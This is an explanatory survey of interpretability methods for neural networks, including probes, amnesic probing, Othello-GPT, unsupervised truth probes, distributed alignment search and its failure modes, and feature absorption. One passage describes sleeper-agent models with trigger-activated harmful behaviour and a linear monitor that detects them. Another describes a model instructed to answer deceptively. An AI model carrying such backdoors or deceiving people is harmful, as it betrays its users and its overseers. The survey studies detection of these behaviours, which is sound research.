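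Researchers still use control tasks, and they now tend to design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. The average margin in AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, but other shortcuts would need their own controls.

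### Removing the property

Even a perfectly selective probe leaves open whether the network uses what the probe reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the property from the activations and checking whether the network got worse at its job. For a property with two values and a linear probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the deletion is a projection:

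$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

If $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4)$ and $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Every altered activation satisfies $\mathbf{w}^\top\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = 0$, so this probe now produces the same output for every input. A second probe, trained on the altered activations, may still detect the property along another direction. The procedure therefore keeps training probes and projecting out their directions until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

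Elazar and colleagues applied it to the final layer of BERT. Without any deletion, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time. Because deleting any set of directions might reduce accuracy, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
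| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read both parts of speech and phrase boundaries from BERT's activations. Deleting the 12-tag version of part of speech lowered BERT's performance by about 32 points, far more than the random deletion did, while deleting phrase boundaries did not lower it at all. The evidence on grammatical relations is much weaker, because deleting them removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random dimensions did nearly as much harm.

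Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy was unrelated to importance for word prediction. The correlation was close to zero, but it covered only six properties, and a rank correlation across six properties must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The contrast between individual properties is better evidence.

The finding about phrase boundaries also depended on the set-up. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, its accuracy was 57.7% before any deletion. Deleting information about phrase endings lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the random deletion. The effect is small, but it is evidence against a general claim that BERT does not use this information.

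A null result from this method is hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a network may hold redundant copies of the information, or reach the same output by another route, so unchanged behaviour does not show that the property was unused. The repeated projections also remove only what linear probes can find. Deleting only one direction is an even weaker test, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) is subtitled "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A drop in performance is also ambiguous, because the deleted directions may have carried other properties. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the deleted labels back and retraining its output stage. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting the relations had probably removed other information as well.

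### Probes as a source of hypotheses

Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network might be causally linked to a concept, and that confirming a hypothesis requires interventions or other probing methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also sees probes mainly as a source of hypotheses. It accepts them for comparing layers but warns against treating low accuracy as proof that a property is absent.

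A probe can generate a hypothesis about where a network represents a concept, but the researcher has to supply the concept. This is why Sharkey and colleagues can call a probe a generator of hypotheses while also saying that probing can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for. When the researcher supplies the carry, training a probe can identify a layer and a direction where the network might represent it. An intervention on that direction can then test the hypothesis.

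The word "only" seems too strict when the hypothesis is about representation. If a researcher claims that layer 12 encodes carries in a linearly readable form, a selective linear probe that succeeds on well-chosen new sums confirms that claim. Sometimes that is enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a planted harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. A linear detector built from a few unrelated question-and-answer pairs identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a monitor has to flag these cases reliably, and it can do so without reading the variable that causes the harm.

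People sometimes also read a probe's weights to see which parts of the activations matter to the network. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model from Google. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and took a probe from earlier work that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the 16,384 latents in a dictionary for the probe's layer, first by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe's, and then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in the latent.

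The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 latents (11%), though that is well above the 2.4 expected by chance. The researchers then removed sets of 16 latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. Removing 54 shared latents flipped 27%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the removals had not simply broken it. The gap narrowed when the researchers chose latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with 12.2% of answers flipped for shared latents and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

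The paper's title is stronger than these findings. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so what the probe decoded did have a causal effect. But it would be a mistake to infer from the geometry of the weights which latents carry that effect. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for how active each latent was, they found 16 latents that flipped 17.6% of answers. Ranking by sensitivity alone did no better than ranking by alignment, with 5.4% of answers flipped. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one dictionary.

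An appendix to the paper may contain a more general warning. Tiwari and colleagues also trained an ordinary logistic-regression probe for the same task with different penalties on large weights. Its training accuracy never fell below 98%, but of the 30 most important latents with no penalty, about 23 stayed in the top 30 under a mild penalty and only about 4 under the strictest. Every probe passed as a test of the same hypothesis, yet anyone who read the weights as an account of the network would have reached a different account for each penalty.

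### The wrong colours in Othello-GPT

Probes can also mislead when the researcher's categories differ from the network's. The best-known case involves Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw each game only as a list of squares, such as C4 or H6, and was never given the board or the rules. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

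Li and colleagues asked whether the model kept track of the board. They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% or more they got on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7%, compared with about 25% on random networks. The researchers then edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a changed disc, and checked whether the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average across 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They concluded that the model uses a representation of the board, and that this representation appears to be nonlinear "in an essential way".

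The first half of that conclusion has held up well, but the second half was an artefact of the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Their linear probes for black and white had an error rate of 25%, somewhat worse than in the original study. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" had an error rate of 0.4%, which was better than the 1.3% for nonlinear probes for black and white.

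A little algebra shows how a change of labels can matter so much. Let $r$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. The colour of the disc, with $+1$ for black, is then the product

$$c = r\,t.$$

Suppose the network stores $r$ and $t$ in separate directions. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum $ar + bt + k$. The possible scores are $a + b + k$ and $-a - b + k$ when the disc is black, and $a - b + k$ and $-a + b + k$ when it is white. Each pair adds up to $2k$. To separate the colours, the probe would need the black scores to be positive and the white scores negative, but then $2k$ would have to be both, so no choice of weights works. The probe can still distinguish empty squares from full ones, which probably accounts for much of its success.

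A hidden layer can compute the product, which is presumably how the nonlinear probe reached such high accuracy. The probe was flexible enough to convert the network's concept into the one the researchers had chosen, so they missed the mismatch even though the information was present in the network.

The case is instructive because Li and colleagues had tested their claim well. They named the target in advance, held out data, compared the result with random networks and intervened on the activations. None of these steps could have revealed the problem. Even the intervention could not distinguish the two descriptions, because interventions based on either one work. Nanda and colleagues flipped discs by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and got 0.10 errors per case, against 0.12 for the earlier method. The linear probe had refuted only the hypothesis that the network encodes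 black and white linearly. The test did not support the broader inference that the board had no simple linear form. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions", and note that "mine" and "yours" seem sensible in hindsight, since the rules are the same for both players.

With the better labels, Nanda and colleagues could also see a limit of the hypothesis. If Othello-GPT first works out the board and then derives the legal moves, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first. Interventions on the board still changed the predictions late in the game (0.112 errors, against 1.988 without intervention), so the model was still using the board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has several ways of finding legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board. The claim that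 the model represents the board has gained support from other architectures. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and report that the models learned highly similar features of the board.

### A probe without labels

All the probes so far had labels, and Othello-GPT shows that labels can impose the wrong concept. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find out what a language model represents as true, including on questions where people might not know the answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "28 + 35 = 63: yes" and "28 + 35 = 63: no". It trains a probe that gives the first a probability $p^+$ and the second a probability $p^-$, and for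 each pair it minimises

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. The probe is trained without labels for which statement is true. Across six models and ten sets of questions, Burns and colleagues found that the resulting probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

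This is a probe for discovery, but it isn't completely open-ended because, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, researchers must still construct data with clear positive and negative cases. A more serious problem is that many things other than truth satisfy the same conditions. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether the sum involves a carry, let $h$ be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has exactly zero loss on every pair, regardless of which statement is true.

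Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) and showed that it happens in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to the questions at random, the probe tended to learn which word was there. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, it tended to learn her opinion. They concluded that methods of this kind pick up whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be what the model knows.

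The earlier successes were real, since the most prominent feature on those questions often did track the right answer. The researchers knew this because they had labels for the test questions. The loss could not have shown it, and there would be no labels for questions that nobody can answer. Labels can also show whether the probe follows Alice's opinion or the truth, if researchers include questions that she gets wrong. But researchers can build that check only for a rival explanation they have already thought of.

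## What does it show when a network can be aligned with a proposed algorithm?

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that researchers can control a network's output through its activations in the way a proposed algorithm predicts. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it comes from interventions and concerns a whole algorithm. It doesn't establish that the network runs the algorithm, though. Researchers train the alignment map to make the interventions succeed, so a high IIA is weaker evidence the more flexible the map is.

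### Distributed alignment search

Researchers usually fit an alignment map with distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Earlier researchers had assigned each variable of an algorithm to its own group of neurons and tried one group after another. That search is slow, and it misses variables that a network spreads over many neurons.

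Geiger and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold

$$h_1 = p\cos 20^\circ - q\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = p\sin 20^\circ + q\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The total is 0.60 for the input (0, 1) and 1.88 for (1, 1), so the network gets both right. Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron stores $p$. She runs the network on (0, 1) but replaces $h_1$ with its value from (1, 1). If her guess is correct, $p$ is now 1, $q$ was 1 already, and the answer should be True. The total comes to only 1.54, so the network answers False. Yet the network does store $p$ and $q$ separately, only at an angle to its neurons. Rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal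 $p$ and $q$ exactly. If the researcher swaps the first of those coordinates instead, the total is 1.88 and the answer is True.

In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation, so distributed alignment search learns it from examples. The researcher writes down the algorithm as a causal model, which lists its variables and how each one depends on the others. She chooses a layer of the network and decides how many rotated coordinates each variable will get. She then draws many pairs of inputs, a base and a source. For each pair she runs the algorithm on the base input, but with one variable set to the value it has on the source input, and records the answer. In the network she makes the matching swap:

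$$\mathbf{x}^{*} = R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{source}}\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{source}}$ are the layer's activations on the two inputs. The matrix $R$ rotates them into the new coordinates. $P$ keeps the coordinates that belong to the variable and sets the others to zero, and $I-P$ does the opposite. $R^{-1}$ rotates the combined vector back so the network can finish its run. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the network's answer match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. After training, the researcher computes the IIA, the share of pairs for which the two answers agree.

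This version still requires guessing the number of coordinates per variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns that number. Each variable gets a boundary that can fall anywhere between zero and the full width of the layer, and a soft mask with values between 0 and 1 lets gradient descent adjust it. The computation required then grows only with the number of variables, whereas trying every size makes it grow with the number of variables times the width of the layer, which could mean thousands of searches per variable in a large model. This reduction allowed Wu and colleagues to look for causal mechanisms in Alpaca, an instruction-following language model from Stanford that is far larger than the networks in the first experiments.

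### Three algorithms for one task

Geiger and colleagues tried their method on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the correct answer is the truth value of

$$(a = b) = (c = d).$$

The answer is True for (A, A, B, B), because both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), because neither does. It is False for (A, B, C, C), because only one pair matches. A small network with three hidden layers learned to do this perfectly, even for objects absent from its training data.

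Several algorithms get every answer right. One works out both equalities and compares them. Another works out only whether $a$ equals $b$ and leaves the rest to the final step. A third carries the identity of $a$ forward and makes all the comparisons at the end. These algorithms give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, but their outputs can differ after a swap. With (A, A, B, B) as the base and (C, C, D, D) as the source, the variable "$a$ equals $b$" is true for both inputs, so swapping it should leave the answer True. If the variable is instead the identity of $a$, the swap puts C where the first A was, and the network should behave as if it had received (C, A, B, B) and answer False.

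This pair separates two hypotheses, but a map that changed nothing would also produce True. The researcher therefore also needs pairs such as the same base with the source (C, D, E, E), where swapping "$a$ equals $b$" should turn True into False. If each equality holds in half of the inputs, a map that changes nothing will score about 0.5, so 0.5 counts as chance.

The table gives the IIA that Geiger and colleagues found in a network with 16 neurons per layer, using eight rotated coordinates for each variable. They took the best of three runs and measured IIA on the training pairs. The last column gives the best result in the first layer from a search over groups of neurons, without rotation.

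| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 1, no rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Only "$a$ equals $b$" | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of $a$ | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The algorithm with both equalities fits the first layer perfectly, while the one that carries $a$ forward does no better than chance anywhere. Without the rotation, a researcher would probably have rejected the algorithm that fits. That algorithm's fall to chance by layer 3 also suggests that the network had combined the two equalities by then and no longer represented them separately.

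Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the coordinates for "$a$ equals $b$" held the relation itself or the identities of the objects, which the network could compare later. They trained a second rotation inside those coordinates to look for the identity of $a$, and its IIA was 0.51. The network seems to have stored the relation there, not the objects' identities.

The same check gave a different result in a language task. Geiger and colleagues took a version of BERT that could already judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained it further on pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word entails the second reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. But a second rotation inside its coordinates found the identity of the first word with an IIA of up to 0.98, and the coordinates also held the identity of the second word.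 Moving both words from one input to another also moves the relation between them, so the coordinates passed the test for entailment although they held only the words. A perfect IIA was therefore compatible with a network that had not yet computed the relation at that layer.

### When any algorithm fits

By definition, an alignment map can be any invertible function, not just a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow all such maps, then under a few other conditions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task.

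The conditions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. Each layer must give different inputs different activations (input-injectivity). At each layer, every possible output must be reachable from some activation (output-surjectivity). The network must also be large enough to give every variable in the algorithm a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely satisfy input-injectivity when their weights are random. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. Output-surjectivity can fail in some language models, though it seems to hold in practice.

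The network that adds two-digit numbers illustrates the proof. The map first gives each ordinary activation new coordinates, chosen so that every coordinate differs from one input to the next. The coordinate that supposedly holds the carry therefore identifies the whole input. Now the researcher runs 23 + 14 and swaps in the carry coordinate from 28 + 35. One coordinate then identifies 28 + 35 and the others identify 23 + 14, a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map has to translate this combination back into an activation, and nothing so far determines which one. Because the coordinates identify both inputs, they are enough to work out that the schoolbook algorithm would answer 47. The map therefore sends the combination to an unused activation from which the network answers 47. Such an activation always exists, because a small enough change to an activation that clearly leads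 to 47 leaves the answer the same.

The network will pass this test on every pair of sums, even if it never computes a carry, because the map contains the right answers. Stating the schoolbook algorithm in advance makes no difference, since the same construction works for any stated algorithm.

The map in the proof is an enormous lookup table, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map could be learned from examples or would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained nonlinear maps, using invertible neural networks. With these maps, IIA on the equality task no longer fell across the layers, and the map with both equalities reached nearly perfect IIA in every layer. The apparent finding about where the network combines the equalities held only for linear maps. On networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most complex map still achieved an IIA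 of over 80%.

Geiger and colleagues had seen a hint of this. Rotations failed to raise IIA on small random networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They treated the experiment as a check that their method cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. The rise is also a reason for caution, since a large enough random network evidently contains structure that a rotation can exploit.

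The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used a standard test, indirect object identification, with sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second of the two named. The researchers fitted nonlinear maps to four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task, yet the algorithm could be aligned with all four. Alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, and somewhat worse for the two small models after training. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the randomly initialised models or the two small trained ones, and these experimental findings are in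 that respect a more serious problem for the method than the theorem is.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. If they allow any map, the test can hardly fail, and they have no principled way to choose a limit in between.

The learned maps also worked on sentences that were not in the training data, so overfitting to the training sentences can't explain the high scores. An experiment in the paper's appendix explains much of this result. The training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still aligned perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. The map for the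 random network had apparently learned something about particular names, while the map for the trained network had found something that applies to names in general.

The complexity of the map also mattered less as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. So how easily an algorithm fits does seem to be informative about the network, even where a good fit alone is uninformative.

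### Other algorithms and other places

A successful alignment also may not be unique. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different subspaces of it. Both results complicate claims that a network uses a particular algorithm and stores its variables in a particular place. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the alignment maps between a given detailed model and a given simpler one are not unique. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under matching interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented.

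An algorithm that stores "$a$ differs from $b$" is only a relabelling of one that stores "$a$ equals $b$", but other algorithms that compute the same function differ in substance. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to compute "($p$ and $q$) or ($q$ and $r$)", where each letter stands for an equality between two objects. By the distributive law, this is the same as "$q$ and ($p$ or $r$)". A network could compute the two conjunctions first, or it could compute $q$ and the disjunction first. The two methods always give the same answer on ordinary inputs but imply different results after a swap. With linear maps, the second method had a higher IIA, and the first fell to near chance in the later layers. Interventions can therefore distinguish such algorithms, provided that the map is restricted and researchers have thought of both.

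### The subspace illusion

Even a linear map can give a misleading success. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how this can happen with only two directions in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). Suppose that one direction in a model's activations separates singular subjects (−1) from plural ones (+1), but no later part of the model uses it. A change along a second direction would alter the verb, but every ordinary input has the value 0 there. Makelov and colleagues call this second direction dormant.

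A singular input is then at the point (−1, 0) and a plural input at (1, 0). Swapping only the first coordinate has no effect on the verb, because nothing reads it. Swapping only the second has no effect either, because it is 0 for both inputs. But a rotation can pick out the diagonal between them. The singular input has the value $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal and the plural one has $1/\sqrt{2}$. Replacing one with the other moves the singular input by

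$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big)\cdot\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big) = (1, 1),$$

so it ends up at (0, 1). The dormant direction is now active and the verb changes to the plural. IIA would count this as a success for a variable that stores grammatical number, although the model chooses its verbs by some other route.

Makelov and colleagues considered such a subspace unfaithful because it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this in a reply the same year. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument as being that a genuine representation need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. A model may write a variable along the diagonal between a direction that later layers read and one that they ignore, and the variable is still real even though one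 of its components is unused. Atticus Geiger, the first author of the paper on distributed alignment search, co-authored both the original paper and the reply.

The reply seems right that having an idle component doesn't make a subspace an illusion. But it doesn't resolve the problem with the example above, where the component that affects the verb never varies until the researcher intervenes. This suggests that a better check is whether the part of the subspace that drives the output already varies with the input when the network runs without intervention.

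That check would not be enough for the cases in *Parasite Features*, where the direction that drives the output can be one the model uses all the time. Sutter, Yao and colleagues require only that one direction separates the inputs, that another steers the output, and that the model doesn't connect the two. They tested Pythia-1b for a deliberately absurd rule that no competent model of English follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They fitted a map that applies a rotation and then an invertible linear transformation of two coordinates, so it is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. Swapping the subject's gender through this map reliably shifted the model's preference between "is" and "are", including on held-out test sentences.

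They also prove that such maps exist under fairly general conditions. Roughly, the inputs in each class must lie close together along the direction that separates the classes, relative to the distance the output direction requires. An invertible linear map can then turn a difference along the separating direction into a shift along the output direction. A version of the theorem with stricter conditions applies to pure rotations.

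### A carry that addition hardly needs

The same paper tests whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, adds by the schoolbook method. The model gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, and the idea that it might use a carry came from a benchmark for interpretability methods. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align the model with this algorithm, but the slightly more flexible map could, and its interventions worked best in layer 20.

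Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved sums to different points in the plane of the two coordinates that the map had found, and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry separated cleanly along one diagonal, while the answer changed by 10 along the perpendicular diagonal. In ordinary runs, the sums stayed in a region where the coordinates did not alter the answer. By contrast, for a real grammatical rule, agreement between a verb and a singular or plural subject, the inputs already lay in the region for the correct verb form.

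Removing the two coordinates lowered the model's arithmetic accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is slightly larger than the usual variation between random choices, but a model that relied on these coordinates for its carries should have lost far more accuracy. As the paper concedes, language models sometimes compensate for removed parts, so the small drop does not prove that the model doesn't use these coordinates for carries.

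A further experiment showed that the direction separating sums with and without a carry could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10. No addition algorithm has a carry worth some other number, so the alignment method had matched the model to algorithms that it surely does not run. The success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model runs the schoolbook algorithm.

### Which safeguards help

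Restricting the map to linear functions is the most common safeguard, and it rules out the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof. It also gives results that depend on the network, such as the differences between layers in the equality task. But the parasite features came from linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA on indirect object identification than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

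How much a search restricted to linear maps misses depends on how networks store variables, and researchers disagree about that. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite several studies that they consider strong evidence for nonlinear storage of some concepts. Part of the disagreement may be about terms, since a variable can lie on a circle within a plane, and some researchers count that as linear. Searching only for linear maps can't settle the question, because it assumes that variables are stored linearly.

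A natural compromise would be to penalize complex maps. Probing researchers have tried several such penalties, including control tasks and description length, but Sutter and colleagues point out that they never agreed on how to weigh complexity against accuracy. There is no agreed way to do this for alignment maps either. Reporting IIA for a range of maps from simple to complex, as Sutter and colleagues did at each stage of training, is probably more useful than picking one map and defending its complexity. Readers can then see that an untrained network needs a more complex map than a trained one, without anyone having to choose a threshold.

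Comparison with random networks, which earlier sections described for probes, would have shown immediately that the perfect scores on indirect object identification were misleading. It may be less useful against parasite features, which exploit directions the network learned in training, such as one that steers verbs. A random network might not have these directions, so a parasite feature could score far above the random baseline.

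Testing on new kinds of input has a similar weakness. Switching to new names distinguished the trained model from the random one, although the evidence comes from one layer of one model. But the direction for gender in Pythia-1b does track gender, so it would presumably separate new masculine and feminine nouns too, and the false rule would pass again.

Testing rival algorithms is a better defence against that. In the equality task, it ruled out the idea that the network simply carries the first object forward. The most informative rivals may be implausible ones, such as an algorithm in which the carry is worth some amount other than 10. If the same kind of map fits those too, its success with a plausible algorithm proves little. This control takes little work, because the researcher only has to change the answers the map learns to produce. Removing the subspace and checking its geometry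 then help show whether the network depends on it in ordinary use.

With these checks in place, a high IIA can be good evidence. Suppose a rotation fitted on some inputs works on inputs of a new kind but fails on random networks and for absurd algorithms, and removing its subspace damages the behaviour. Then the network very likely has a variable at that layer that does what the algorithm's variable does, at least for inputs like those tested. An algorithm the researcher hasn't considered may still fit equally well. If she reports only a high IIA from a flexible map, she has shown that some way of changing the activations produces the predicted answers, which Sutter and colleagues' theorem may have guaranteed from the start.

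### What a failed alignment rules out

A low IIA can result from the wrong algorithm, layer, number of coordinates or type of map, or from a poor search. The two-neuron network failed the first test only because the researcher had not rotated its activations. In the equality task, the algorithm with the single variable "$a$ equals $b$" scored 0.90 in the first layer, while the algorithm with both equalities scored 1.00. The coordinates that held "$a$ equals $b$" for the second algorithm should have worked for the first too, so a poor search probably caused the lower score.

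Training an alignment map can also appear to have failed shortly before it succeeds. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map to the smallest random Pythia model, the loss stayed level from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly, so they would have recorded a failure if they had stopped at step 5,000. They also trained maps for five versions of the 410-million-parameter model that differed only in random seed. They could not align one of the versions that had learned the task, even with a complex map, and they suspect that they had not tuned the training enough.

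Their most careful study of a failure concerns an algorithm for the equality task that uses the identity of $a$. Even nonlinear maps scored around 50% on this algorithm, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. With 1.28 million training examples, IIA stayed below 0.55 even on the training set. With only 1,000 examples, the same kind of map reached more than 0.99 on those examples. The network had therefore not erased the identity of $a$, but the map was too small to recover it for a large number of inputs. This may be because, in the first layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 20 times nearer to each other than the closest inputs that did not. The failure is consistent with the view that the network organises its activations around the equalities rather than the objects.

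A failure with a restricted map can be more informative than a success with a more flexible one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a search limited to rotations found no carry. A more flexible map did find one, but it used coordinates that the model could add almost as well without. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that language models represent numbers along a helix. A model that adds by turning along a helix may have no separate carry to find.

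## Do dictionaries recover the features a network uses?

Dictionaries recover some of a network's features, mainly common ones, but the scores researchers use to judge dictionaries are poor at showing which latents match real features. This is a particular problem for exploration, because a researcher who browses a dictionary for unnamed mechanisms assumes that its latents match the network's features. Training only minimises reconstruction error while limiting how many latents are active, and a dictionary can do well on both counts with directions that do not match the network's features.

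### How the wrong dictionary can have the lower loss

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" along a direction $\mathbf{a}$ and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{b}$, both of length 1. Since "short" starts with S, its activation is $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each direction. Another dictionary keeps the latent for $\mathbf{a}$ but replaces the second with the diagonal between the two directions, also scaled to length 1. Both reconstruct "short" perfectly:

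$$\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b} \;=\; 1\cdot\mathbf{a} + 1\cdot\mathbf{b} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The faithful dictionary uses two latents with a total activation of 2, while the unfaithful one uses one latent with an activation of about 1.41. On other words that start with S, the two dictionaries behave identically. The unfaithful dictionary therefore has the same reconstruction error and a smaller sparsity penalty. It would lose this advantage if $\mathbf{b}$ sometimes occurred without $\mathbf{a}$, because its two latents could produce $\mathbf{b}$ alone only if one had a negative activation, which the ReLU prevents.

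Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first produced it in artificial data with four known features and a dictionary of four latents. The dictionary recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only alongside a second, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

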